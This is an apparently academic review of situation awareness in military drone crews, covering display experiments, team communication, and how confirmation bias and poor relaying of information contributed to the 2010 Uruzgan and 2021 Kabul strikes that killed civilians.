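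In July 2002, a 64-kilobyte add-on let FalconView show one position from one Predator, but only if someone ran a cable to each computer. By December, the developers were using a program written for a rescue helicopter to send the data over a network. In February 2003, they added a tool that could show the position and camera view of every Predator in the air. They had released an imperfect version, found out what annoyed people, and fixed that next.

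This remedy was a display, so better displays and better crew work are not really alternatives. The case for crew work does help explain why the plain map caught on after the three-dimensional view had disappointed. FalconView already had 22,000 copies in use, and the new tool answered questions that staff were asking. Hastert was describing his own side's project, though, and gives no data on whether people made fewer mistakes with it.

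Home-made software has its own dangers. In *Roundtable XII-9* (2021), by Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, Audrey Kurth Cronin recounts that Chinese hackers stole FalconView in 2005 and that the Pentagon then moved back towards central control. Stephen Biddle makes a more basic criticism in the same collection. He finds Lindsay's argument persuasive but can't always tell whether the cases test it or only illustrate it, or how much good information practice matters compared with numbers, firepower or morale. Much of the fieldwork on drone crews has the same weakness. An observer who already thinks that interaction matters can explain any success or failure by the quality of the interaction. Experiments are a better check because the researcher decides in advance what to change.

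### Separating the team

Cooke and colleagues built a laboratory simulation in which three people fly a drone together. One controls the aircraft, one operates the camera, and one plans the mission. In two experiments with 20 teams, each team flew several 40-minute missions. Some teams sat together and others worked apart, and the researchers made some missions busier than others.

Busier missions changed how well teams performed. Separating team members changed what they knew and how they worked together, but not how well the team performed. Interactive team cognition would lead us to expect teams to find a way to get the same work done despite such changes. Across their wider series of experiments, Cooke and colleagues even list a consistent advantage for teams that were apart or did not share information, though it was too small to detect statistically.

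Twenty teams is a small sample, however. If ten sat together and ten worked apart, and the researchers compared a single score for each team, they would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. Scoring several missions per team makes the comparison more sensitive, but the experiment could still miss a moderate drop in performance from working apart. Someone who defends the individual view of awareness could also argue that the knowledge that changed may not have been what the task required.

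A third experiment used five expert teams to see how good performance could get. Several learned the task unusually fast. Their distinguishing feature was a long history of working together over a network, for instance in online video games, and Cooke and colleagues think this background alone may have been enough to explain their speed. The result fits their theory well. But people who have played together for years are probably also quick with screens and controls as individuals, and with only five teams it is hard to separate the effect of teamwork from that of individual skill. A stronger test would mix the members of experienced teams and see how much of the advantage remained.

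### Sharing a screen

*Improving Human Ground Control Performance in Unmanned Aerial Systems* tested whether teams do better when both members can see everything. Forty students, all amateur drone pilots, worked in pairs to supervise five simulated drones. One student in each pair controlled the drones on the map and the other watched their batteries. Half the pairs shared a large touch-sensitive wall display, and the rest had separate screens. Each pair did one ordinary four-minute run and one in which a drone's battery suddenly fell to 30 per cent. Halfway through each run, the experimenters asked every student one question for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

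| Correct answers, out of 20 students | Shared screen | Separate screens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run: perception | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary run: comprehension | 18 | 16 |
| Ordinary run: projection | 17 | 13 |
| Battery failure: perception | 19 | 15 |
| Battery failure: comprehension | 18 | 14 |
| Battery failure: projection | 18 | 10 |

The students with a shared screen gave 55 correct answers out of 60 in each run. Those with separate screens gave 49 in the ordinary run and 39 when the battery failed. The only statistically significant difference was in projection during the battery failure, when half of the students with separate screens couldn't say what would happen next.

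The other measures followed the same pattern. In the ordinary run, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many drones they brought home or how many questions partners asked each other. After the battery failure, pairs with separate screens brought home fewer drones (p = 0.045) and asked more questions (p = 0.002). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the type of screen had no effect.

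When something went wrong, the pairs with separate screens talked more but still did worse. This supports Salas's view that people use conversation to build awareness. It also shows that conversation can't always make up for missing information, which supports the display designers' case too.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Partners worked on the same run and talked to each other, so their answers were not independent. If partners always gave the same answer, each group would effectively have only ten results, and the difference in projection would be borderline significant (p-value about 0.05). The shared screen was also a touch-sensitive wall, so its size or novelty may have helped. The only emergency was a single weak battery in a four-minute task.

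Earlier experiments by Cheryl Bolstad and Endsley, which the 2021 paper reviews, make it even harder to draw a general rule. In one, two-person teams trained in each other's roles did equally well with shared and separate displays when the workload was low. When it was high, teams whose members could see each other's full displays did worse than both teams with separate displays and teams whose members saw only the most relevant parts of their partner's display, possibly because a second full display gives a busy person more to read. A crew may therefore benefit from seeing a partner's screen in a brief emergency but be better off with a summary during a long, busy mission.

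### What talk costs

Every message takes someone's time. If eight people share one voice channel and each makes a ten-second report every two minutes, they fill 80 of every 120 seconds, which leaves little time for questions. Chat lets several people write at once, but someone still has to read it all. In *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams*, Almirao, da Silva and colleagues (2007) treat coordination as an extra load on operators who already have too much information about targets. They designed displays that would let operators see, without asking, some of what their teammates were doing, such as whether a strike team had scheduled an attack on a target.

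Relaying messages can also cause problems, as the people in Drury's tent found minutes after they had corrected the airstrip. Just as the bombs were landing, an order to return the drone to base arrived by chat. It had gone from operations staff at a distant command centre to an intelligence officer, then to the lieutenant, who had to pass it to the mission commander. The lieutenant objected to this route because nobody along it could answer a question about the order. Her commander wanted to know who was behind the nickname "SAC" on the message, so that he could judge whether to trust it.

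Chat messages between the tent and the command centre were taking up to nine minutes to arrive. The drone had turned for home but was zooming in to keep the buildings in view, so staff at the centre saw video still fixed on the airstrip and thought the crew was disobeying the order. Those staff said the order was given out of concern about F-5 jets, which nobody in the tent or the shelter had known were nearby. The people in the tent had blamed it first on radio interference and then on passing transport planes.

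The team's own report could also mislead. The lieutenant said that at least three buildings had been destroyed, but when Drury asked her later, she was sure only of the first and the third. Someone reading the official damage report would have had no reason to suspect this doubt. Crew members can pass on guesses as easily as observations, so their conversation can produce false confirmation just as software can.

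Rank slowed the earlier correction. The staff sergeant gave up as soon as the major said he was busy, before she could explain why the call was urgent. The lieutenant was also junior to him, but she was in charge of the tent's work and could walk to the shelter. A Reaper crew's imagery analysts are usually at another site, so they can't do the same. Drury recommends marking messages by urgency and requiring people to attend to urgent ones whatever the sender's rank. This might have got the staff sergeant a hearing, as long as people didn't mark everything as urgent. It would not have made the crew believe her, because they had already found a reason why the ridge was missing and held on to it for several minutes after the lieutenant challenged them.

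A whole organisation can hold on to a mistaken view in the same way. Lindsay served in 2007 and 2008 with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province, where Navy SEALs strongly preferred raids to negotiation. According to Cronin's summary of his account, the SEALs wanted targets, the analysts were eager to supply them, and neither group looked hard at the weak intelligence behind them. Reports contained misspelled names and left out tribal connections. Members of the task force communicated plenty but rarely asked whether they had captured the right person. US Marines nearby used much less technology. They walked among the local people and could check and correct what they had heard as they went.

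## The case that a unified picture can mislead

Critics of the unified picture think better displays and smoother teamwork can make mistakes like the Anbar task force's more likely, because people have little reason to question a picture when everything in it seems to fit.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, objects to situational awareness as a military ideal. Armed forces tend to treat it as a complete view of the battlefield, achievable by collecting and combining enough data. Suchman argues that people decide what counts as a threat before the data arrive, so more data can make a mistaken category look better supported. The geographer Derek Gregory makes a similar case in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a long essay on his website, Geographical Imaginations, as does Alexander Holder (2021) in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*.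 Both work from the records of a single strike.

### How expectation fills in a picture

A sensor picks up only part of a scene. An infrared camera shows that someone is standing beside a truck, but not the colour of their clothes. A drone's video has no sound from the ground. Somebody also has to choose where to point the camera, and anyone who relies on the video can't take into account what lies outside the frame.

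Much of what the camera shows is ambiguous. A dark bar across a man's chest may be a rifle, a tool or a fold of cold cloth, and observers tend to see whichever they expect. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour.

The observer then records the result as a word, such as "convoy", or a map symbol. The critics distrust a tidy picture more than an untidy one because the person who receives that word or symbol can't tell what the camera missed or how much the observer was guessing.

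Some arithmetic shows how confidence can grow without any real evidence. Suppose a crew thinks some travellers are equally likely to be fighters or civilians. It then notices that they drive together, post lookouts, pray at dawn and turn off the direct road. If the crew believes that fighters are twice as likely as civilians to do each of these things, the odds become

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1

or a probability of 94 per cent. But civilians crossing dangerous country might do all four just as often as fighters. In that case the signs carry no information, and the probability is still 50 per cent.

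### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US drone crew saw all four signs in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. At about three in the morning, a Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb factory. The team heard the Taliban on the radio calling fighters together for an attack. The team's captain was the ground force commander, and an air controller beside him relayed messages to and from the aircraft.

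At 4:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship found three vehicles driving south, five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The controller replied that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Holder points out that the only connection between the vehicles and the Taliban messages was that both were in the same area.

The controller was about to order warning shots into the ground ahead of the vehicles. The gunship's crew couldn't make out who was in them and suggested using a nearby Predator, which had a better camera. The controller agreed and held back the warning shots, adding that "we would really like to take out those trucks". Because a better camera was available, the plan changed from turning the vehicles back to looking for grounds to destroy them.

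The Predator's crew in Nevada reported "definite tactical movement" within minutes. The pilot later told investigators he meant that the people were not moving in the random way he would expect of normal civilians. Gregory asks how the travellers could have known what an American pilot considered normal.

At 5:29 the sensor operator noticed cold patches on the men's chests. The pilot explained that people in the area had been wrapping weapons in their clothes so they couldn't be identified. After that, if the crew couldn't see a rifle on someone, they could take it as a sign that he was hiding one.

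They had some reason to think so. The sensor operator recalled a recent strike on men whom a crew had watched for hours without seeing a rifle, and photographs taken afterwards showed weapons. But crews see such photographs only of people they have attacked, so they seldom learn about the unarmed men they left alone. Failing to see a weapon should also have made the crew less sure. If the odds start even and armed men manage to hide their rifles 60 per cent of the time, seeing none lowers the probability that they are armed to

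(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

#### How children became adolescents

Image analysts at an air base in Florida were watching the same video. At 5:36 they typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and asked where, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Two minutes later, the pilot told the controller there were two "possible" children. The analysts' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators, didn't include the word "possible".

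At 7:38 the pilot passed on a fuller count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes everyone, including the analysts, had settled on "adolescents", and the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder observes that the description changed without any change on the ground.

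Women and children were in fact travelling in the two rear vehicles. To keep the picture sharp, the sensor operator had mostly followed the leading pickup, whose passengers were all male, which left the other two vehicles partly or completely out of the frame. As a result, the soda-straw view mostly showed the crew the people who best fitted their expectation.

The travellers stopped at 6:17 for the dawn prayer. According to a survivor, both men and women got out, but the later count still included no women. The crew treated the prayer as typical of the Taliban, though it is an ordinary start to the day for a devout Muslim. The lead analyst in Florida also found it suspicious, because she had been taught in training that fighters pray before an attack. Having more observers did not correct the assumption, because they all shared it.

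#### Flanking or leaving

By 6:40 the vehicles were heading west instead of towards Khod. The ground commander thought two F-15 jets had alarmed the drivers into changing course, but in Holder's excerpts from the crew's transcript, the sensor operator says "kinda west" several minutes before the jets flew over. The sensor operator attributed the westward heading to the road.

At 7:08 the controller suggested that the vehicles were either avoiding his team or flanking it (circling round to attack from the side). The lead analyst was following them on FalconView, the mapping program that staff had adapted to show where Predators were looking. She typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The Predator's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed her view on to the controller. She didn't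 know this, and she had no way to contact the controller herself.

The pilot later defended this as the cautious choice, because assuming the vehicles might attack was safest for the troops. His argument makes sense if only the troops are in danger, but it leaves out the danger to the people in the vehicles.

By about half past eight, people in four places had come to different conclusions:

| Who | What they used | What they concluded | What they did |
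|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysts in Florida | Video and a digital map | The vehicles were leaving | Told the Predator crew, who did not pass it on |
| A colonel at Bagram | Video, but no map | The vehicles were closing in | Telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike |
| Operations centre at Kandahar | Video, maps and text chat | The vehicles were moving away | Planned to stop and search them |
| Ground commander at Khod | Radio reports and Taliban messages, but no video | The vehicles were circling round to attack | Ordered a strike |

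The colonel told investigators he had assumed the vehicles were closer because time had passed since he first heard of them. An icon in the corner of his video showed they were travelling southwest, but he had missed it. At Kandahar, a military lawyer asked for the distance between the vehicles and the troops, which was 12.8 kilometres in a straight line. He saw nothing hostile in the video and advised against a strike. His colleagues arranged to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander didn't hear of this plan.

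The ground commander's team had left its portable video receiver behind, and the Predator crew didn't know that he couldn't see their video. He had the least visual information but a very coherent account of events: the Taliban were calling fighters together, his men had reported women and children leaving nearby villages as if before a battle, and the vehicles seemed to complete an encirclement. At 8:06 his controller, who had said "if" an hour earlier, asked the pilot to report "as soon as" the vehicles turned towards Khod.

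The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. To do so, they would have had to average at least 38 kilometres an hour, even on a straight road. A helicopter pilot estimated that they would need about three hours, or little more than 4 kilometres an hour in a straight line. For much of the morning, the vehicles had rarely gone faster than 16 kilometres an hour.

The attacking helicopter crews also had a misleading picture. The ground commander had asked for air support as a precaution, but the crews received a report that troops were already fighting. Heavy weapons were also mentioned in their radio traffic, though the Predator crew had never found any. Their briefing map marked bomb hotspots and insurgent positions, which gave them many reasons to expect enemies, but nothing on it suggested that families might be present.

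They fired at 8:46 and destroyed all three vehicles. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, they stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing. Someone reported women within six minutes and children within 25. The passengers had no weapons. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together for safety.

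#### Counting the dead

The sources disagree about how many people died. Village elders identified 23 dead, while US investigators put the number at 15 or 16, according to Holder. The military's summary, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The US Army paid compensation for 23 deaths, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

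#### Who was to blame

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed poorly functioning command posts, the Predator crew's reporting, the ground commander's decision and badly defined terms. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force. A later Air Force inquiry concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's role. In its view, the pilot had reported the vehicles' position and direction as asked, and the ground commander had decided what they meant. But the commander made that decision without knowing that the analysts disagreed.

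The crew's words dominate most accounts because the military recorded and released them. Holder warns in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that the transcript has everything the crew said and heard, but includes other people's words only when they spoke to the crew over the radio. Readers feel they are in the room in Nevada and can forget about the rooms in Florida, Kandahar and Bagram.

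Holder's example is a remark just before the strike, when the sensor operator told the intelligence coordinator to remember "Killchain!" The journalist Andrew Cockburn interpreted this as a reminder to concentrate on the business at hand, which readers would naturally take to mean the killing. But the crew's safety observer told investigators that coordinators typed the phrase into the chat room to keep irrelevant messages off the screen. Critics, like drone crews, can fill in an ambiguous record with what they expect.

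Holder's strongest claim needs the same caution. He writes that nobody in the transcript considers that the passengers might not be Taliban, and attributes this to the crew's search for evidence that would satisfy the rules for a strike. He doesn't accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians. This is a good account of the conversation between the crew and the controller, but the investigation's interviews, unlike the transcript, show that the lawyer at Kandahar doubted the vehicles were a legitimate target.

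### Kabul, 29 August 2021

A bombing during the US evacuation from Kabul airport killed 13 American service members. Three days later, amid intelligence warnings of another attack, drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation.

In September 2021 the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had been a mistake and said the military had watched the car for about eight hours. Ahmadi dropped off his last passenger and drove into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, where observers saw one man approach the car and judged him to be an accomplice. Commanders chose that moment to strike because the car was stationary, and they set the missile to explode inside it to reduce the risk to civilians. It hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

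Once the observers had taken Ahmadi's car for the bomber's, they interpreted each new stop as part of a bomber's day, so eight hours of watching did not amount to many independent checks. The New York Times obtained files from the military's first investigation through a lawsuit and reported on them in January 2023. Analysts had concluded that a package held explosives partly because people handled it carefully, and that an erratic route was an attempt to avoid surveillance. The careful handling and the erratic route would also fit an aid worker's ordinary errands.

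The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that investigators interviewed 29 people and that the full report is classified. He found no crime and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

He also found that one child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) lists the failure to notice this child among the errors behind the strike. The video contained the information the crew most needed, but they were watching for a bomber and his accomplices.

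The crew was under time pressure because the car, if it started to move, could cover three kilometres in less than four minutes at 50 kilometres an hour. But it was parked, and two minutes would have been enough to stop the launch if someone had seen the child and spoken up.

### What better communication could have changed

The two strikes went wrong in different ways. In Uruzgan, the camera seldom showed the two vehicles carrying women and children, and people misread much of what it did show. Even so, people in two places had drawn the right conclusion before the strike, but it did not reach the person making the decision.

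Better communication would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the Uruzgan strike. The officer on duty at Kandahar told investigators that his centre would have stopped it if the ground commander had reported his plan. The ground commander insisted he had, between 8:20 and 8:30. The surviving records can't settle this, because the investigators' copies of his reports end well before then.

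This part of the story supports the other remedies as much as the critics' case. The colonel might have noticed his mistake if a display had kept the video's position on a map, and a crew that passed on disagreements would have told the ground commander what the analysts thought. The commander and his controller built a single story from radio reports, and he never had a unified picture in front of him.

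The Kabul strike supports the critics more strongly. Said recommended better sharing of situational awareness during a mission, but said better communication might not have prevented this strike. If everyone believes that the car belongs to a bomber, sharing the picture more widely only spreads the mistake. He also recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias and suggested giving someone the job of questioning the strike team's conclusions, which comes close to accepting the critics' view of the problem. They would add that if this person sees only the team's video and intelligence, he or she could easily come to share its assumptions.

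McHale recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it implied that every adult man was a fighter, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, agreed. The Army later warned in its guidance that "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good reason. A plain description such as "three vehicles, 12 kilometres away, driving southwest" would have given the ground commander more information than "flanking" did and left more room for doubt. But the journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that "military-age male" was still in use, and a crew can think of people as targets without using the term.

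### Successes that nobody studies

In the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, senior officers credit drones with vastly improving their ability to tell friend from foe. The same article warns that video can push commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing, and that extra analysts may slow a decision when soldiers are in danger. Even so, a force without cameras would still have to decide whom to attack, with less information.

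The Uruzgan case contains evidence for this view too. The lawyer watched a fairly poor copy of the video and judged it correctly, and after the strike the Predator's camera helped to reveal the mistake within minutes. People noticed what they hadn't expected to see when they had a different question in mind or when the scene changed.

Studying two disasters also can't show how often the picture is wrong. Two mistaken strikes would be an error rate of 10 per cent if there were 20 strikes in total, but 0.1 per cent if there were 2,000. The critics would need to know whether crews also explain away missing weapons, and call a change of direction "flanking", before strikes that turn out to be justified. If they do so just as often, those habits alone don't explain the failures. Holder accepts that a single case can't establish what is normal without comparable cases, though he finds it worrying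 that investigators treated so much of the crew's reasoning as unremarkable.

Other failures may also have gone undiscovered. After the Kabul strike, journalists reached the scene and quickly contradicted the official account. The Intercept (2021) concludes from what emerged that the evidence behind such strikes is "often razor thin". Journalists might never investigate a mistaken strike in a remote valley, and the military could go on counting its victims as enemies.

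Outsiders have few ways to learn how drone crews work. Jackman (2023), in *'Manning' the 'unmanned'*, describes attending military conferences and a commercial training course because access to crews is so restricted. Holder asks governments to release transcripts, cockpit recordings and video from operations that went well, as well as those that ended in an inquiry.

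## Does combining displays make operators know more?

In a simulator, researchers know where every vehicle and person is, so they can score an operator's knowledge, which no strike inquiry can do. Their experiments provide good evidence that giving every display the same orientation helps operators. The evidence that one screen is better than several is mixed, and much depends on how designers combine the information. Operators' own sense of how much they know is an unreliable guide to how well a display works.

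### Turning every display the same way

Rabe and Hansman tested reference-frame alignment at MIT with 80 people in four experiments. They wanted to know whether one person could do the work of both pilot and sensor operator, and suspected that converting directions between displays was one obstacle.

Experiments 1, 3 and 4 used a flight simulator. At the start of each trial, participants had 15 seconds to study a satellite picture and a description of the target. They then had to find the target in the drone's video and squeeze a trigger, while steering the aircraft in a circle by hand. For the rest of the orbit, which took 3 minutes and 12 seconds, they kept the camera on the target. Every 10 to 20 seconds a light blinked, and their reaction time gave a rough measure of how much attention they had to spare. A red asterisk representing a fleeing suspect then crossed the video, and they reported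 whether it was going north, south, east or west.

On the traditional display, the video turned with the camera. On the aligned one, north stayed at the top, as on the map. Alignment improved results in all three experiments:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong directions | 6% → 1% | 4.7% → 1.1% | 2% → 1.1% |
| Wrong targets | 22% → 15% | 4.4% → 0.7% | 2.9% → 0.7% |
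| Median time saved in naming a direction | 0.3 to 0.5 s | 0.27 s | 0.56 s |
| Median time saved in finding the target | 0.7 to 4 s | 0.55 s | more than 0.8 s |

The drop in wrong directions in experiment 3 is convincing. Sixteen people flew 17 trials each and gave about 12 answers per trial, which comes to about 1,600 answers with each kind of display. The percentages therefore represent about 75 wrong answers with the traditional displays and fewer than 20 with the aligned ones.

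The fall in wrong targets is less certain because people chose only one target per trial. If half of the 272 trials used aligned displays, the percentages correspond to six wrong targets without alignment and one with it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. In experiment 4, people chose four wrong targets without alignment and one with it. The combined split of ten to two would happen by chance about 4 times in 100 if the trials were independent. The harder searches in experiment 1 also favored alignment, so it probably does prevent some wrong choices, but the estimate of the effect's exact size is unreliable.

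The time savings in the table are based only on correct answers. A person who picks the wrong building loses further time correcting the mistake, so the true saving is probably larger. Experiment 1 showed the biggest saving in finding targets, perhaps because its descriptions were more complicated. To find the building on the southeast corner of an intersection, a person may have to convert between the satellite picture and the video several times. In experiments 3 and 4, people only had to find a car approaching an intersection from one side.

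#### The north arrow

Many control stations already put an arrow on the video to show which way is north. In experiment 1, the arrow helped people name a direction 0.16 seconds faster but didn't help them find targets. Every display in experiments 3 and 4 had an arrow, so the gains from alignment were in addition to any gains from the arrow. Operators still have to notice the arrow and do the conversion themselves. The colonel at Bagram missed the direction icon on his video before the Uruzgan strike.

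Experiment 2 tested the arrow without any flying. Twelve people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, one of them turning, and clicked on the fixed copy at the place marked on the turning one. The arrow reduced the median time by an estimated 2.4 seconds, while alignment reduced it by 14.8 seconds. Alignment also brought the clicks closer to the target by 2.6 per cent of the screen's width, compared with 0.3 per cent for the arrow. The time savings were much larger than in the simulator, probably because people had no time to study the picture beforehand and many of the targets were not distinct objects such as a car or a building.

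#### Limits of alignment

Alignment didn't help people keep the crosshairs on a target, which they could do without knowing where north was. It had little effect on their steering either, even when Rabe and Hansman replaced the cockpit-style view with a version with north at the top. Many participants turned their heads to work out whether to bank left or right. Some still seemed to imagine themselves in the cockpit when no display showed a cockpit-style view.

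In experiment 4, alignment mattered slightly less once the target started moving, although Rabe and Hansman had expected it to matter more. The time it saved in naming a direction fell by 0.06 seconds.

A more serious practical objection is that a picture taken from a low angle has a natural top and bottom, so putting north at the top turns buildings and people upside down when the camera faces south. The two pictures in experiment 2 differed only in rotation, so the experiment could not show whether this makes it harder to recognise a person or see what someone is carrying. A crew could instead turn the map to match the video, but north would then keep moving on the map, and the crew would again have to convert directions when speaking to troops. Rabe and Hansman chose north because people usually describe surveillance targets by compass direction, but they accept that other work may call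 for a different choice.

### One screen or several

Experiment 3 also compared separate displays with a combined one. The separate version showed the map, the cockpit view, the satellite picture and the video in four windows. In the combined version, the video covered the middle of a large map, and the flight symbols lay on top of both. Participants used a switch to see the satellite picture or the part of the map hidden by the video.

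Combining the displays did not make people faster or more accurate at any task. They chose the wrong target somewhat more often with the combined display, but there were only about seven wrong choices in the whole experiment. They also reacted to the blinking light 0.04 seconds more slowly, possibly because the combined display took more of their attention. Another possible explanation is that the light was at the left edge of the screen, near the separate video window, whereas the combined display drew people's eyes to the centre.

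This is evidence against the idea that fewer windows are always better, but it isn't a fair test of Cooper and Goodrich's design, which used registration to line the video up with the ground it showed. In experiment 3, the map and the video had different scales, so a road that ran off the edge of the video would not have continued on the map around it. Participants may have saved some eye movements, but they still had to work out which part of the map the video showed.

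In experiment 4, Rabe and Hansman removed the cockpit-style view in half of the conditions, because participants in experiment 3 had found that they could steer by the curve of the ten-second prediction line on the map. Without the cockpit view, people named directions 0.06 seconds faster and found targets 0.35 seconds faster. The share of wrong targets fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent, but if half of the trials lacked the cockpit view, this is a drop from only four wrong targets to one, which could easily be chance.

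The time savings are surprising because participants said they hadn't been using the cockpit view. The view may have distracted them anyway, though Rabe and Hansman don't claim to know the reason. The result applies only to steering left and right. A pilot who has to control altitude or recover from a fault needs information that the line on the map doesn't show.

#### Recent designs

*FleetScape* shows how hard it is to put everything in one view. Its designers first tried to use a three-dimensional model of the city as the operator's only workspace. Pilots said they also needed a stable overview and a short list of each drone's status, so the final version included a flat map, a status board and a panel with live video. The pilots used the model most, but turned to the flat map when they couldn't tell which way to rotate the model, and to the status board when an alert came in. One pilot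 switched off a layer of scanned points because it cluttered the view.

Drone inspectors face a similar problem with headsets. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Rebensky and colleagues that showing all the flight data and the camera's video on one head-up display can clutter it and increase mental load.

Splitting information between displays can also make operators miss some of it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which software advises the person supervising the drones. An early version put alerts from the drones in one tab and the software's advice in another. Operators felt pressure to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice. In response to operators' comments, the designers put both in a single tab, in different colours. Those comments are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison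 of the two layouts.

Merging displays seems most useful when an operator would otherwise have to relate separate items to each other or might overlook one of them. Spreading a list of battery levels over a model of a city, by contrast, adds little. None of these projects supports a simple rule about the number of screens.

### Video in its surroundings

In 2006, Jill Drury, who had recorded the confusion over the missing ridge, studied a registered display with Goodrich and two other colleagues. Their experiment, *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, tested whether people know better where things are when the video is shown within a computer-drawn landscape.

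Twelve employees of a technology company watched two recorded flights, each about 13 minutes long, and looked for lost hunters in orange jackets. For one flight, the display showed the video within drawn terrain, with an outline of the drone seen from behind. For the other, it showed only the video, at the same size. The participants couldn't steer the drone or move its camera. When they spotted a hunter, they marked the position on a paper map.

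The marks were off by an average of 54 millimetres with the terrain and 66 millimetres without it, on a map about 250 millimetres wide. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but these averages include hunters that nobody marked.

#### The 125-millimetre rule

People sometimes declined to mark a hunter because they had no idea where the drone was. Drury and colleagues scored every unmarked hunter as an error of 125 millimetres, half the width of the map, because they reasoned that a complete guess would be about that far out. Otherwise, someone who was lost for most of the flight could have scored well by marking only the two or three easiest hunters. Some marks were off by as much as 183 millimetres.

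125 millimetres is a reasonable estimate of the error from a blind guess. If the map were square and the hunters were spread evenly over it, a random mark would be off by about 130 millimetres on average. But always marking the centre of the map would reduce the average error to about 96 millimetres, and most participants knew more than someone who could only do that. Under the rule, a person who never saw a hunter also counts the same as one who saw the hunter but couldn't place the mark. The terrain was meant to help only with placing the mark.

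Readers can use the published results for each person to check how much depends on the rule. The averages are consistent with 11 hunters on one flight and 12 on another, so readers can subtract the misses and calculate the average error of the marks.

| Scoring | Video in terrain | Video alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses count as 125 mm, all 12 people | 54 mm | 66 mm | 0.04 |
| Same rule, without the person who marked nobody with video alone | 51 mm | 61 mm | 0.09 |
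| Marked hunters only, same 11 people | 32 mm | 40 mm | 0.2 |

The terrain gives better results each time, but the difference is statistically significant only when the rule is applied and all 12 people are included. One participant's scores show why. With video alone, this person missed seven hunters but placed the other four with an average error of about 6 millimetres. With the terrain, the person missed only four, but the average error was about 39 millimetres. The terrain therefore looks better for this person with the rule but much worse without it.

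Leaving out the misses is also wrong, because it rewards people for staying silent. A better experiment would have asked people for their best guess about every hunter they saw and how sure they were. This experiment moderately supports the idea that surrounding terrain helps people place what they see. The Air Force's picture-in-picture studies, in which drawn terrain helped people find landmarks faster, strengthen that support.

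### Feeling informed and being informed

Suppose an operator answers 20 questions about a scene. With an old display, the operator is sure of 12 answers and gets 14 right. With a new one, the operator is sure of 18 and still gets 14 right. The operator is more confident with the new display but doesn't know more, and may stop checking some of their wrong answers.

The Air Force's animated transition between drone cameras may have had this effect. Lefebvre and colleagues had 13 people monitor four simulated drones and switch between them on command. In half the trials, the picture changed instantly. In the other half, a 6.5-second animation pulled back from the old scene, jumped to a wide view of the new one and flew in towards the target. Labels marked tanks, friendly troops and the forward air controller directing strikes.

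Participants rated their awareness higher with the animation (p = 0.037), and 11 of the 13 said it had helped them find targets. On the awareness probes, they made five errors with the animation and four without it.

The probes were a weak test, though. If the analysis used one question from each trial, people got only nine of 104 answers wrong, which left little room for improvement. Typical questions concerned the colour and shape of the controller's symbol, or which type of tank the person had marked first. These questions didn't test whether people understood the layout of the new scene, which the animation was meant to show.

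The participants' camera movements suggest that they did learn something about the layout. Their first movement after the switch was about 12 degrees closer to the target's direction with the animation (p = 0.031). But they took 28.7 seconds to find and mark the first tank with the animation, compared with 22.6 seconds after an instant switch. People watching the animation had to wait 6.5 seconds to regain control, while those without it used that time to zoom out. When Lefebvre and colleagues timed the search only from when the camera had fully zoomed out, participants were 2.3 seconds faster with the animation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

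The adjusted time is a better measure of what people had learned, but the unadjusted time matters more to a crew switching to a drone over troops under fire, because those troops have to wait while the animation plays and the operator zooms out. Letting operators skip the animation would remove part of that wait, and several participants in an earlier trial asked for that kind of control.

#### Knowledge that ratings miss

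People's ratings of their own awareness can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In a smaller study before the main experiment, Lefebvre and colleagues compared two curved flights towards a scene with a straight one. Twelve people watched each flight and then drew a line from memory towards a coloured flag. They were more accurate after the straight flight (p = 0.005), although the overall comparison of all three paths fell just short of significance. Their awareness ratings did not differ significantly.

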